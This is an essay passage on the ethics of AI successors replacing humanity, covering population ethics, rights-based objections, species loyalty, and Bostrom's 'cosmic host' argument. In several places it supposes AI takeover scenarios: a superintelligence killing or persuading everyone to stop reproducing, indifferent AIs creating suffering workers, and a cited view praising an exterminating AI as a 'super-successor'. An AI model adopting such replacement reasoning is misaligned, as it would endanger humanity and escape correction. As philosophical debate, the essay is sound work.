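Evolution has produced something like pain in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence that built worker robots or software agents might give them pain for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, partly because they had to live with one another, but a superintelligence without rivals would have no such need. How much suffering would result depends partly on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, a careless AI could create an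 enormous number of victims, but there might be few if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

If an AI with room for 10³⁰ life-equivalents used a billionth of its capacity for such workers, there would be 10²¹ miserable lives. MacAskill estimates that, given our uncertainty about morality, suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. At the upper end, it would take 10²² equally intense happy lives to outweigh the suffering. Those lives would need only a hundred-millionth of the AI's capacity, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to create them, and without them the result would be worse than a barren Earth.

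Aligned AIs could cause the same harm. The paper lists anthropocentrism as one route to mass suffering, since an AI that cared only about humans would be indifferent to pain in its own subroutines. Barnett's argument also supports this, because he expects efficiency to determine whether AI workers are conscious, and the most efficient design may be the same whoever is in charge. Judged on welfare alone, an unaligned AI that took care not to create pain could therefore be a better successor than an obedient one whose owners didn't care. But owners who later learned that their machines were suffering could order a redesign, which nobody could do with an indifferent superintelligence.

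## Do the ancestors have claims that numbers cannot outweigh?

Suppose an AI successor would be conscious, cause almost no suffering, and fill the galaxies with lives much better than ours. Many people would still object to its replacing humanity, because they think the people already here have claims that a better future doesn't cancel. Some appeal to the right not to be killed, and others to loyalty to their own species. Still others think that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake, or that much of what people do now would lose its point if no humans came after them.

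The ancestors' claims differ in strength. A claim might forbid replacement outright, or it might only be a reason against it, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. A weaker claim might permit humans to resist without implying that the successors do anything wrong.

### Dying out and having died out

The philosopher Émile Torres asked in 2025 why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone on Earth. Torres doubts this will happen, but thinks the question is harder than it looks. Nearly everyone agrees it would be bad because billions of people would suffer and die early, but they disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason. Torres therefore separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead.

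What Torres calls equivalence views hold that anything bad about human extinction lies in how it happens. Further-loss views hold that the absence of humans afterwards is bad too. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, though most oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

| View | If a catastrophe kills everyone | If everyone freely chooses to have no children |
|---|---|---|
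| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and the loss of the future may be far worse than the deaths | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, better afterwards | Better than continuing |

To illustrate the second column, Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone it is wrong to have children, so the species dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view has no grounds to object if the arguments are good and nobody is pressured. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

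The existence of a successor makes the most difference to how people with further-loss views judge extinction. If extinction is so bad because future welfare is lost, machines with good lives could supply that welfare. People who regard human extinction as the worst of all disasters may therefore object least to replacement. Some of them wouldn't even call it human extinction. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes a superintelligence built here, and that Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not die out while one is working to replace *Homo sapiens* and the other is horrified by the idea.

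Even pro-extinctionists may not welcome machine successors. A pessimist who wants humanity to end because life contains too much suffering has no reason to want machines that also suffer. Someone who wants humans gone to protect forests and rivers won't want data centres there instead.

Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but thinks that dying out in a catastrophe would be worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. In bad times, people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but if it were, and they knew it, they would have nothing to relieve their despair.

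In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published surveys about human extinction, with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and lets the survivors recover. They seemed to be thinking mainly about the immediate deaths. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm, or when it meant losing a utopian future. The researchers didn't ask whether a utopia of machines would make up for human extinction.

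### What a right to life rules out

A surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need his organs, and most people think this would still be true if there were fifty. The visitor isn't a resource for other people to use. Killing eight billion humans to make room for better beings would treat each of them as a resource, so each would have their own complaint, however well the successors lived.

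Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The people alive now could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to kill them for the sake of successors. Successors who would exist only if the killing happened can't reject a principle that forbids it, because under that principle they would never exist.

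A right to life rules out violent replacement, even if it is so quick and painless that nobody notices. It also rules out taking the food or sunlight that people need to live. A related right to decide whether to have children rules out secretly sterilising everyone, even if the last generation then lives in comfort. But people who freely choose not to have children do not wrong anyone. If an asteroid kills everyone and another species evolves later, no one has violated a right.

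Gradual transformation is harder to judge. People may change their own bodies if they know what they are agreeing to. But if an upload isn't the same person as the original, a company that destroys its customers' brains while promising them immortality is killing them. Whether it is killing them therefore depends largely on whether Moravec is right that a person is a pattern, which an upload could preserve.

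Persuasion by a superintelligence raises a similar problem. An AI that could talk eight billion people out of having children could probably talk them into believing something false. Anyone checking whether the choice was free would have to rely on arguments they might be unable to assess.

Respecting these rights would in practice make complete replacement very unlikely. Torres cites estimates that the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to last is between 150 and 40,000. Even 40,000 is only one in 200,000 of the people alive today. If that many people insisted on having children, lived near enough to one another and had enough children to replace themselves, the species could continue and coexist with the machines.

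The main objection is that a right which no benefit could outweigh seems fanatical. Many philosophers who believe in rights accept that it can be permissible to kill one innocent person to prevent a sufficiently great disaster. Suppose the right not to be killed is outweighed when violating it saves a million lives for each person killed. Killing eight billion people would then require a benefit of 8 × 10¹⁵ lives, and a future of 10³⁰ lives is more than a hundred trillion times that.

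But the successors aren't in danger. If nobody creates them, they don't die, and on a person-affecting view nobody has lost anything. Hardly anyone thinks a couple may kill their neighbour to afford two more children, however happy the children would be. So even if claims can be overridden to prevent a large enough disaster, it doesn't follow that they can be overridden to create new lives. Someone who sees no moral difference between saving a life and creating one will reject this reply, and will probably think that enough successors could outweigh the ancestors' claims.

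Rights also apply to gambles. If building a superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 800 million. A right to life can't forbid every risk of death, or nobody could drive past a pedestrian. But on most theories of rights, it would be wrong to impose a large risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, mainly for the benefit of beings who don't exist yet, even if the gamble had a high expected value. These rights therefore forbid particular ways of replacing humanity, and reckless attempts to do so, but not replacement itself.

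### Loyalty to one's own species

In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defended the ordinary habit of caring more about human beings because they are human. People can have this habit without believing that humans are important to the universe, which has no point of view. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns explains Williams's distinction by saying that it wouldn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots had our capacities, but it might matter to us.

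Peter Singer and others call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists seldom admit that skin colour is their whole reason, and usually make up others, such as that the people they despise are less intelligent. By contrast, he argued, people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason and feel no need to add to it.

Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth and know our history well. They conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He thought that even if they were right by any impartial standard, a human who helped them would be something like a collaborator with an occupying power, and the only question left would be which side one was on.

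Singer thinks we can judge impartially how well the universe as a whole goes. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, quote his view that if sentient beings exist only on Earth, how well the universe has gone depends entirely on how well things have gone for them. On this view, a human can ask whether the universe would go better if aliens had their way, and might have to admit that it would.

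People also ask Williams's question in ethnic wars, where it has been used to excuse terrible things. If humans had enslaved a billion aliens, and an alien army came to free them, loyalty to our species would be a poor reason to fight for the slave-owners. So loyalty must have limits, and Williams's case doesn't show where they are. His case is most convincing where humans only want to stay alive.

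If loyalty permits humans to favour their own kind, it presumably permits machines to do the same. A neutral observer who accepted both permissions would have no reason to tell either side to give way. Loyalty therefore permits humans to resist replacement, and may require them not to betray one another, but it gives the machines no reason to stop.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, made a more personal case against successionism in 2025. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind and says biology built this preference into her. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists deny that such a preference counts at all.

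She has no objection to very gradual improvement where each generation endorses the next, as in our own evolution from apes, which she calls chimps. She contrasts this with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be as admirable as any descendants the chimps could have had, but they have replaced the chimps.

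The example combines an objection about rights with one about partiality. Sterilising the chimps without their consent would violate their rights even if the llamas were their grandchildren. To test partiality alone, the example would need chimps who chose to stop having children while the llamas flourished. Panickssery would presumably still see a loss, and many people would agree with her, but this version is less shocking.

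She doesn't require her descendants to be biological. In principle, she might accept a simulation in which her uploaded family and their descendants evolved very quickly and later repopulated the world, if it had no errors and every generation in between really lived. She values her children for themselves, not for their capacity to produce grandchildren. She also thinks a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

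One commenter compared her preference for humans to the urge to hurt people who oppose us, which is also built in but which we try hard to suppress. Someone replied that the urge to hurt people undermines our other aims, whereas we can love our own kind without giving up much else. The first commenter answered that a preference for humans could also conflict with other aims, such as a world with more joy and more varieties of mind. Evolution gave us both drives, so we can't decide which to keep by looking at where they came from.

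Another commenter asked what "kind" means, since it might be DNA, shared culture or an unbroken line of descent. The commenter suggested that anyone who is happy for their grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist of sorts, and disagrees with other successionists only about which successors are acceptable. Someone else pointed out that we can't define goodness precisely either, but still prefer good things to bad ones. When pressed, this person defined their own kind as the people they love and who love them, along with those who share a certain Enlightenment morality, a group that might include an AI.

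The requirement that each generation endorse the next also needs to specify when the endorsement must come. A third commenter had changed so much since 2010 that his earlier self would have been horrified, and he had fought the changes for months, yet he now fully endorsed them. If only later endorsement counts, nearly any transformation could pass, since the new beings may well approve of themselves, but requiring endorsement beforehand might force people to refuse changes they would later be glad of.

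Another commenter proposed dividing the universe. People with ordinary attachments to family and biological life would have everything within a billion light-years, and impartial maximisers would have the rest. A reply estimated that we can reach about 10 billion light-years in every direction, which would make the nearer region (1/10)³, or a thousandth, of the reachable volume. One critic objected to the risk of pursuing this future rather than to the size of the share, saying that people with ordinary attachments don't want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance of utopia.

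### Keeping what is valuable

People can also object to replacement without favouring their own side. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, even an alien would have a reason to regret its loss.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity itself has final value, and sustaining it is the right way to respond to that value. He compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He thinks humanity is special partly because of its complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, sense of history, and ability to produce and appreciate art and science.

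Frick observes that one can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza has no reason to build a second one. If humanity has final value, we have a reason to prefer that many trillions of people live one generation after another for a very long time, rather than all at once before dying out. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference which happened. The reason to prefer the longer history doesn't get any stronger if ten trillion people live in each century instead of ten billion.

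Finneron-Burns points out that comparing humanity to a monument is misleading, because humans die, and suggests comparing it to a forest instead. Anyone who wants a forest to last has to keep planting trees, although they needn't plant more forests. Valuing humanity therefore requires new people, but she finds it unclear how many.

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, defended a similar attitude towards valuable things in general. He argued that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it beyond the amount of value it contains. Someone who would exchange any painting for a slightly better one may care about beauty, but isn't attached to any of the paintings. Cohen thought we should accept some loss of value to keep the particular things we have. His view implies that being better isn't enough to justify successors replacing their ancestors. But he didn't think we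 must always keep existing things, so a large enough improvement could still justify replacement.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against all views on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. He admits that such views are more attractive at first sight than simply adding up welfare. He compares a series of possible futures with an extinction in which people stop being born and the last generation lives out its life, so nobody dies early.

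Extinction is better than a future in which everyone is miserable. Almost no one thinks that humanity is so valuable in itself that endless generations should suffer to preserve it. Fanciullo expects his opponents to agree that extinction is still better if every future life would be barely not worth living. If every life would be barely worth living, survival is better. But if these slightly good lives were changed into slightly bad ones, one at a time, survival would have to stop being better than extinction at some point.

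Suppose a slightly good life is worth +ε and a slightly bad one −ε, and let F be the additional value of humanity's survival in the same units. If half the lives are good and half are bad, total welfare is zero. Changing *k* of the good lives into bad ones makes it −2*k*ε. Survival is then better than extinction as long as

F > 2*k*ε

If survival stops being better as soon as *k* is 1, then F is at most 2ε, the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad life. That would be a tiny value for the whole of humanity. If survival stays better at higher values of *k*, defenders of F have to explain why it stops being better at one value and not another, and Fanciullo thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

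Defenders could reply that the two values are too different for exact comparison. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, and one more scientific paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Extinction and survival with slightly negative welfare might be roughly equal in the same way. But the defenders still think survival would be worse if every life were bad, so the rough equality must end at some point, and they have no better explanation of where that point is.

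This is a real difficulty, but people are often unable to say exactly where a threshold lies. Few people could say exactly how many headaches would be as bad as a broken leg, and they don't conclude that headaches are harmless. Fanciullo shows that nobody knows how large F is, but this doesn't show that F is zero.

The uncertainty matters more in a choice about replacement. If humanity's final value, F, can be measured in lives at all, 10³⁰ good lives might well exceed it. Otherwise, its defenders can't tell us when a better future would outweigh it. Either way, F is a reason against replacement, but of unknown strength. That reason disappears if Fanciullo is right that only welfare counts, because machines with equally good lives would do just as well.

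### Could a successor continue humanity?

Replacement would destroy humanity's final value only if the successor weren't a continuation of humanity. Finneron-Burns tests what "humanity" means with three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives. In the first, a catastrophe leaves so few people that they can barely keep themselves alive. In the second, a virus destroys people's ability to reason, ending science, art and complex language. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She expects most people to think that humanity has ended in all three.

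That suggests humanity is a set of abilities and achievements, together with the flourishing they make possible. But machines could have all of these. Uploads or conscious AIs might continue our science and music and live longer, better lives than we do. Toby Ord accepts this, and says that any new moral agents we give rise to should count as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns comments that thinkers who hold this view don't seem concerned about humans at all, only about what humans can do.

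She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this standard, a world of brilliant machines without humans is no better than human extinction with no successors. She recognises that anyone who includes bodies has to explain why they matter, and she appeals to the kinship that Williams described, so her account depends on partiality. Someone who felt the same kinship with uploads of their own parents would have no reason to exclude those uploads.

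A thought experiment of Frick's also makes it harder to insist that humanity can continue only in human bodies. He imagines generations of humans who know nothing of those before them, so each has to start from nothing. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. A machine civilisation with a full record of our history might preserve more of humanity in this sense than those humans would.

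Lavazza and Vilaça start from the premise that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. This premise seems to count against replacement, but they conclude that if climate change or incurable viruses were about to end the species, we should pass this value on to artificial heirs, such as humanoid robots that learn to imitate our best characteristics. They even suggest that a superintelligence that wiped us out would be a "super-successor", since it would incorporate much of what humans have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had both good and bad descendants.

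Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal is for an emergency, so it doesn't support replacing a humanity that could have survived. It is also weaker if the heirs aren't conscious. They say that heirs should be at least sentient or rational, and that even unconscious ones could preserve our knowledge for any aliens who visited. But if humans are valuable because they are sentient, conscious and rational, a machine that feels nothing keeps only part of that value.

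### Who would our work be for?

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone is infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early in the second case, yet Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. He suspects that even activities with no obvious connection to the future, such as art and scholarship, would seem less worthwhile.

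If Scheffler is right, we depend on people who don't exist yet, as they depend on us. He also sees a connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. People who value singing, friendship or family celebrations generally want these to continue after they die.

Machine successors could continue some human projects. A mathematician who hopes others will build on her theorem may not mind whether they are human. But a treatment for Alzheimer's disease is useful only if there are humans whose brains age. A grandmother who teaches children a dying language might be pleased if a machine recorded it, but she probably wants people to speak it to each other. Even the mathematician could be discouraged if her successors would prove everything she was working on in an afternoon.

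The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler that many things, including music and friendship, would keep their value without future generations. Scheffler's prediction is also hard to test. People adapt to a great deal, and nearly everyone already knows that humanity will end some day, but this doesn't spoil their work, apparently because the end isn't near.

Part of the argument is about how people would feel, and that part wouldn't apply to a replacement nobody saw coming, because unsuspecting people would go on working happily until the last moment. But if a project really is worth less when nobody will benefit from it, their ignorance wouldn't change that. The cancer researcher would have spent her life on something that failed, whether or not she ever found out.

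People in the past may have a similar claim. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, whose view Fanciullo also criticises, argue that letting humanity die out would wrong those who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because their sacrifices are worthwhile only if those generations exist and have good lives. Machines might make some of these sacrifices worthwhile. Someone who went to prison for defending a scientific truth might be content with any heirs who kept looking for the truth. But someone who died in a war to protect her grandchildren's country probably had human grandchildren in mind.

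On Scheffler's argument, as on Kaczmarek and Beard's, replacement involves a loss, which is smaller the more of our purposes the successors share. Coexistence would avoid most of that loss, since the machines could pursue their own projects while humans continued with theirs.

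## What changes if other superintelligences already exist?

So far, we have found humanity small only in comparison with its own successors. If other civilisations have already built superintelligences, both humanity and its successors are small compared with theirs. Suppose a million civilisations elsewhere have each launched a successor of 10³⁰ life-equivalents. Ours would add about a millionth to the total, and the 10¹¹ humans who came before it would make up about 10⁻²⁵ of it. The ratio of all ancestors to all successors doesn't depend on the number of civilisations, but one civilisation's share of the total does.

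In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft mostly in outline form, Bostrom (2024) argues that we may have reason to build a superintelligence that respects the norms of powerful minds elsewhere. He thinks it may be selfish to care only about life on Earth, and arrogant to insist that our own norms prevail at any cost.

### Why powerful minds probably exist elsewhere

Bostrom calls these minds the cosmic host, meaning those whose preferences and agreements "dominate at the largest scale". The host could include civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs a simulation we live in.

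He thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several independent ways. If we live in a simulation, somebody runs it. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere and doesn't loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. A finite universe could still be large enough to contain many. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict vast numbers of other universes, and string theory seems to allow them. Humans could also create a host by building a superintelligence.

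Some of these routes depend on unsettled questions about probability. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Suppose a quantum coin flip decides whether there will be a simulator who runs vast numbers of simulations of people like us. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we live in a simulation is about 50 per cent. If both happen, the simulated people certainly exist and far outnumber everyone else, so we are probably among them. Yet Bostrom points out that the expected number of simulated copies of us, weighted by branch, is no greater when both outcomes happen.

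He also concedes that the observable universe may contain nobody else. Much of the case for a host therefore depends on simulators or on minds too far away for their signals ever to reach us.

### How they could have norms without contact

The host may care what happens here but be unable or unwilling to intervene. It may be too far away, or a simulator may need history to run undisturbed. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but wouldn't inject the child with a serum to guarantee it.

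A distant civilisation could influence us without any communication if each side can roughly predict how the other behaves. Suppose we want less suffering everywhere. The distant civilisation could prevent some suffering where it lives, but might do so only if it expects newcomers like us to respect its wishes. Realising this gives us a reason to respect those wishes.

Members of the host could use similar reasoning to coordinate with one another. Advanced societies that have AI advisers and can redesign themselves may also drift towards the same values. Bostrom doesn't rule out that nearly all misaligned AIs go wrong in the same direction. Even enemies might support a common norm, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. But he allows that the host could be disorganised, with members working against one another.

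*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes another way to agree without contact. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's coordination games, in which people who can't communicate try to choose the same answer. In the paper's version, the players come from successful civilisations with no shared history and try to give the same verdict on a moral question. They can use only the question itself and what they know about the pressures that shape civilisations that survive and grow. Their verdict may not be morally correct, but a norm can work as long as everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

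### Why a newcomer might defer

Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. The prudential reason is that the host may affect things we care about, now or later, and may treat us according to how we behave.

One moral reason to follow cosmic norms is that they might be part of morality. Another is ordinary consideration for others. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train has asked to keep the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it anyway may still have a moral reason to leave it open. A guest may have reason to follow odd house rules, and a new immigrant to obey laws she had no part in making. Finally, if moral truth doesn't depend on anybody's wishes, minds that know far more than we do about nearly everything else probably know more about morality too.

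The comparison with the train is imperfect because the other passengers have said what they want. The host has said nothing that we know of, so we would be deferring to our own guess about its wishes. There must also be limits to what a host can demand. Bostrom's immigrant obeys laws that she thinks are mildly harmful, which doesn't show that she should obey a monstrous one. Anyone who believes in a right to life will deny that a cosmic norm could require killing the ancestors.

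Bostrom's account doesn't require that. He thinks a "good cosmic citizen" would be cooperative and modest, and might keep some resources for its own purposes. It would not decide how much say it had in setting the norms. The host might give one vote to each civilisation or to each joule of free energy, or give more votes to civilisations that came earlier, and we shouldn't insist on whichever system seems fairest to us. He adds that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong, which would be a problem for anyone who wants successors to fill the galaxies with as much welfare as possible.

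### Would they care about the ancestors?

Humans know little about cosmic norms, often have no motive to follow them, and can do almost nothing beyond one planet. A superintelligence could do much more on the host's behalf, so Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build one, although a quarrelsome one might be worse than none. A superintelligence that fully shared the host's aims would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this, which limits how much harm it could do by the host's standards.

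Whether the host would want superintelligence soon depends partly on whether the host cares about the people who live before it arrives. A century hardly matters on an astronomical timescale, but it matters a great deal to the people living in it. Bostrom estimates that about 5 per cent of all the humans who have ever existed are alive now, and that around 60 million die each year. He says this is 1.4 per cent of the living, but it is about 0.75 per cent of eight billion. His 5 per cent implies 160 billion births so far. Using the Population Reference Bureau's figure of 117 billion, it would be about 7 per cent. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, about one in 2,000 of all the humans who have ever lived would die in each year of delay.

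A few decades make little difference to the total for animals, because a far smaller share of them are alive now. They matter much more for digital minds, whose number and sophistication, taken together, may be doubling about once a year, as Bostrom suggests. If this continued, the total experience of digital minds to date would double every year. A one-year pause in AI capabilities just before superintelligence could therefore double the amount of digital life lived before superintelligence, or more than double it if growth was slightly faster. If the pause also stopped the growth, it would add about 69 per cent.

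Many of those who live before superintelligence may be machines. Whether more time would be good for them depends on whether they are conscious and have good lives. It is also unclear what counts as death for a digital mind, since its files may survive and someone could restart it.

If we live in a simulation that started recently, people alive today could be a much larger share of everyone who has really lived. The simulator might also be able to continue the lives of people who have died in it.

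Bostrom tentatively concludes that these effects matter less to the host than whether we ever build superintelligence. He thinks most delays would make permanent failure more likely, though he accepts that racing could also end in a war that destroys everything. The yearly risk of extinction is now quite low, but the risk of permanent stagnation may not be, and he expects both to rise soon. A regime could cause stagnation, for example, by using AI to censor dissent and detect disloyal thoughts. Progress can continue long after whatever drives it has failed, so by the time anyone notices that it has stopped, it may be too late to restart it.

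He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer a year ahead of its rivals stops voluntarily to double-check its safety measures. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban anyone from running advanced AI. The voluntary pause is likely to end because competitors will catch up. The ban is more likely to become permanent, since attitudes may harden and the agencies that enforce it may gain power.

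But even a host that wanted superintelligence might accept some risk of never building one in return for a better one. Suppose a superintelligence built now has a 50 per cent chance of being friendly to the host, that a pause would raise this to 60 per cent, and that an unfriendly one is worth nothing. The pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below one in six. If an unfriendly superintelligence is worse than none, the host should accept an even greater risk. Bostrom, however, finds it very unclear whether a later superintelligence would suit the host better.

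### One more draw from the same distribution

One could argue that we needn't worry about what our superintelligence values. Suppose the host consists of superintelligences built by humanlike civilisations, and that together they already have every goal we might give ours. Whatever method we use, we add one more superintelligence from the same distribution. If a third of the host wants a certain thing, ours has a one in three chance of wanting it too. Adding ours this way seems fair to the existing members.

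In an appendix, Bostrom calls this inference very shaky. Humanlike civilisations may have created only some of the host's members, and their superintelligences may have unusual values. Cosmic norms might also give more weight to more powerful members, or reflect shared ideals rather than a simple count of preferences.

The argument also assumes that goals don't refer to whoever has them. If a hundred superintelligences each want high reward for themselves, they gain nothing from another one that wants high reward for itself. They would prefer a newcomer that wanted the existing superintelligences to get high reward.

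Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. How cooperative the AI is depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily limited resources would satisfy it. He says human values seem fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

Suppose an AI can have either one galaxy for certain or a 1% chance of 100 galaxies and otherwise none. The expected number of galaxies is one in both cases, so an AI that values every galaxy equally would be indifferent. If *n* galaxies are instead worth *n*/(*n* + 1), each extra galaxy adds less value. One galaxy for certain is then worth 0.5, and the gamble is worth 0.01 × 100/101, or about 0.0099. An AI with these values would much prefer a small, secure share and could leave the rest to others. An AI that values every galaxy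 equally has more reason to fight for all of them, even against long odds.

On the total view, more resources always make more value possible, because a hundred galaxies can hold a hundred times as many good lives as one. Other superintelligences might therefore find it hard to coexist with a successor built to create as much welfare as possible, even though the argument from numbers makes this kind of successor attractive.

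If alignment failures tend to produce AIs that want a lot of resources, the host might want us to solve alignment. But if failures nearly always lead to the same goal, and most of the host consists of AIs that have it, the host might prefer us to fail. If failures lead to several competing goals, the host may again prefer us to succeed.

Bostrom also suggests that it might be easier to build an AI that wants only modest resources than one fully aligned with human wishes. Such an AI might satisfy the host without caring about humans. It would have less to gain from taking the ancestors' share of resources, but the host's approval wouldn't guarantee that the ancestors survive.

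### Giving weight to the values of distant agents

A related argument is that agents who reason alike should help each other even if they will never meet. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a very large universe probably contains many agents similar to you, and helping them gives you evidence that they help you. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017.

You don't cause the distant agents to help, so the argument depends on evidential decision theory or something like it. It differs from acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate bargain by predicting each other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* explains that a party to acausal trade usually wants to verify that the other is cooperating, which this argument doesn't require.

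Suppose a million distant people share your values and another million don't. Everyone can do something that costs their own values *c* and benefits the other group's values by *b*. If you decide to help, you learn that others who reason like you are probably helping too. Let this raise the chance that each person with your values helps by *r*, and the chance that each person with different values helps by *d*. Your values gain *b* whenever someone in the other group helps, but lose *c* whenever someone in your own group does. Helping is therefore good for your values overall if *bd* > *cr*, which is the same as

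*b*/*c* > *r*/*d*

If your choice is equally good evidence about what people with your values and people with different values will do, you should help the second group whenever they gain more than you lose. If it is only a tenth as good as evidence about the second group, they must gain more than ten times what you lose, so you should care a tenth as much about their values as about your own.

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden (2023) advises people who care enough about the whole universe that large effects on distant places would dominate their decisions. He guesses that the weight for other humans' values is at least 10 per cent, though he is quite uncertain. He would be surprised if the weight for the values of aliens that evolved as we did were more than half.

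If other superintelligences already exist, human extinction is slightly less bad, provided aliens would use the space we left. On Finnveden's earlier estimate, they would take roughly two-thirds of it, so if their use of it were half as valuable as ours, they would make up for about a third of the loss. He thinks how an AI from Earth would treat aliens may matter more. He estimates that cooperation of this kind could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that even a misaligned AI would treat them well.

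Finnveden is less sure whether the argument is a reason to give any weight to the values of misaligned AIs. Their minds and circumstances differ more from ours, so our choices may be weak evidence about theirs. They may also not care about distant places, or may reject the argument. He would be surprised if their values deserved more than half the weight of ours, and concludes that the argument doesn't significantly reduce the value of alignment work. In principle, people could give AIs backup goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of, in case alignment fails. But he finds it very hard to tell whether a given change would help or do harm.

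The argument could also give a misaligned AI a reason to spare humanity, even if it didn't care about humans at all. Finnveden suggests that an AI that accepted it might give humans a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing them. This would require some distant agents to care more about preserving civilisations like ours than about other uses of the same resources. By sparing humanity, the AI would benefit those agents, and it could expect similar agents to benefit its own values elsewhere.

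DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea can guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. He also sketches a model in which agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. If *d* were a thousandth of *r*, for example, helping would be worthwhile only if it did more than a thousand times the good it gave up. Agents with different values would then cooperate little. The same problem applies to Wei Dai's indirectly good successors, which are good for us only if our policy is linked to the policies of agents with different values.

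### The weakest assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a critique of Bostrom's argument posted on LessWrong, identifies six assumptions, each of which depends on those before it:

1. Rationality: some version of rationality is a useful guide to how aliens and superintelligences behave.
2. Existence: there are, or will be, other advanced civilisations.
3. Coordination: at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact.
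4. Preferences: they have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
5. Normativity: some of these preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
6. Discoverability: a superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent for each step, the chance for the whole chain falls below 2 per cent.

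Coordination is one of the weakest steps in the argument. Messages between civilisations in contact would take thousands or millions of years, which leaves little room to negotiate. If one could impose its will on the other, the result would be domination, not a shared norm. Civilisations without contact would need to reason alike to coordinate, although they may have very different minds. The assumption about preferences is also uncertain, because some advanced civilisations might hide or have no interest in what others do. If only a few want to influence the cosmos, it is hard to see why their wishes should bind everyone else.

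Discoverability looks weakest of all. A superintelligence might conclude by reasoning alone that other minds exist without learning what they want. An infinite universe could contain some minds that want us to build superintelligence and others that want us not to. To follow the majority or the most powerful, the superintelligence would have to know their relative numbers or strength. Minds beyond the reach of any signal can't reveal their wishes to it, though a simulator might.

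Bostrom's partial answer is to keep options open until we know more. This works only if those who later learn the norms are willing to follow them. He expects superintelligences to follow norms that serve their interests, but they may need moral motives to follow the rest.

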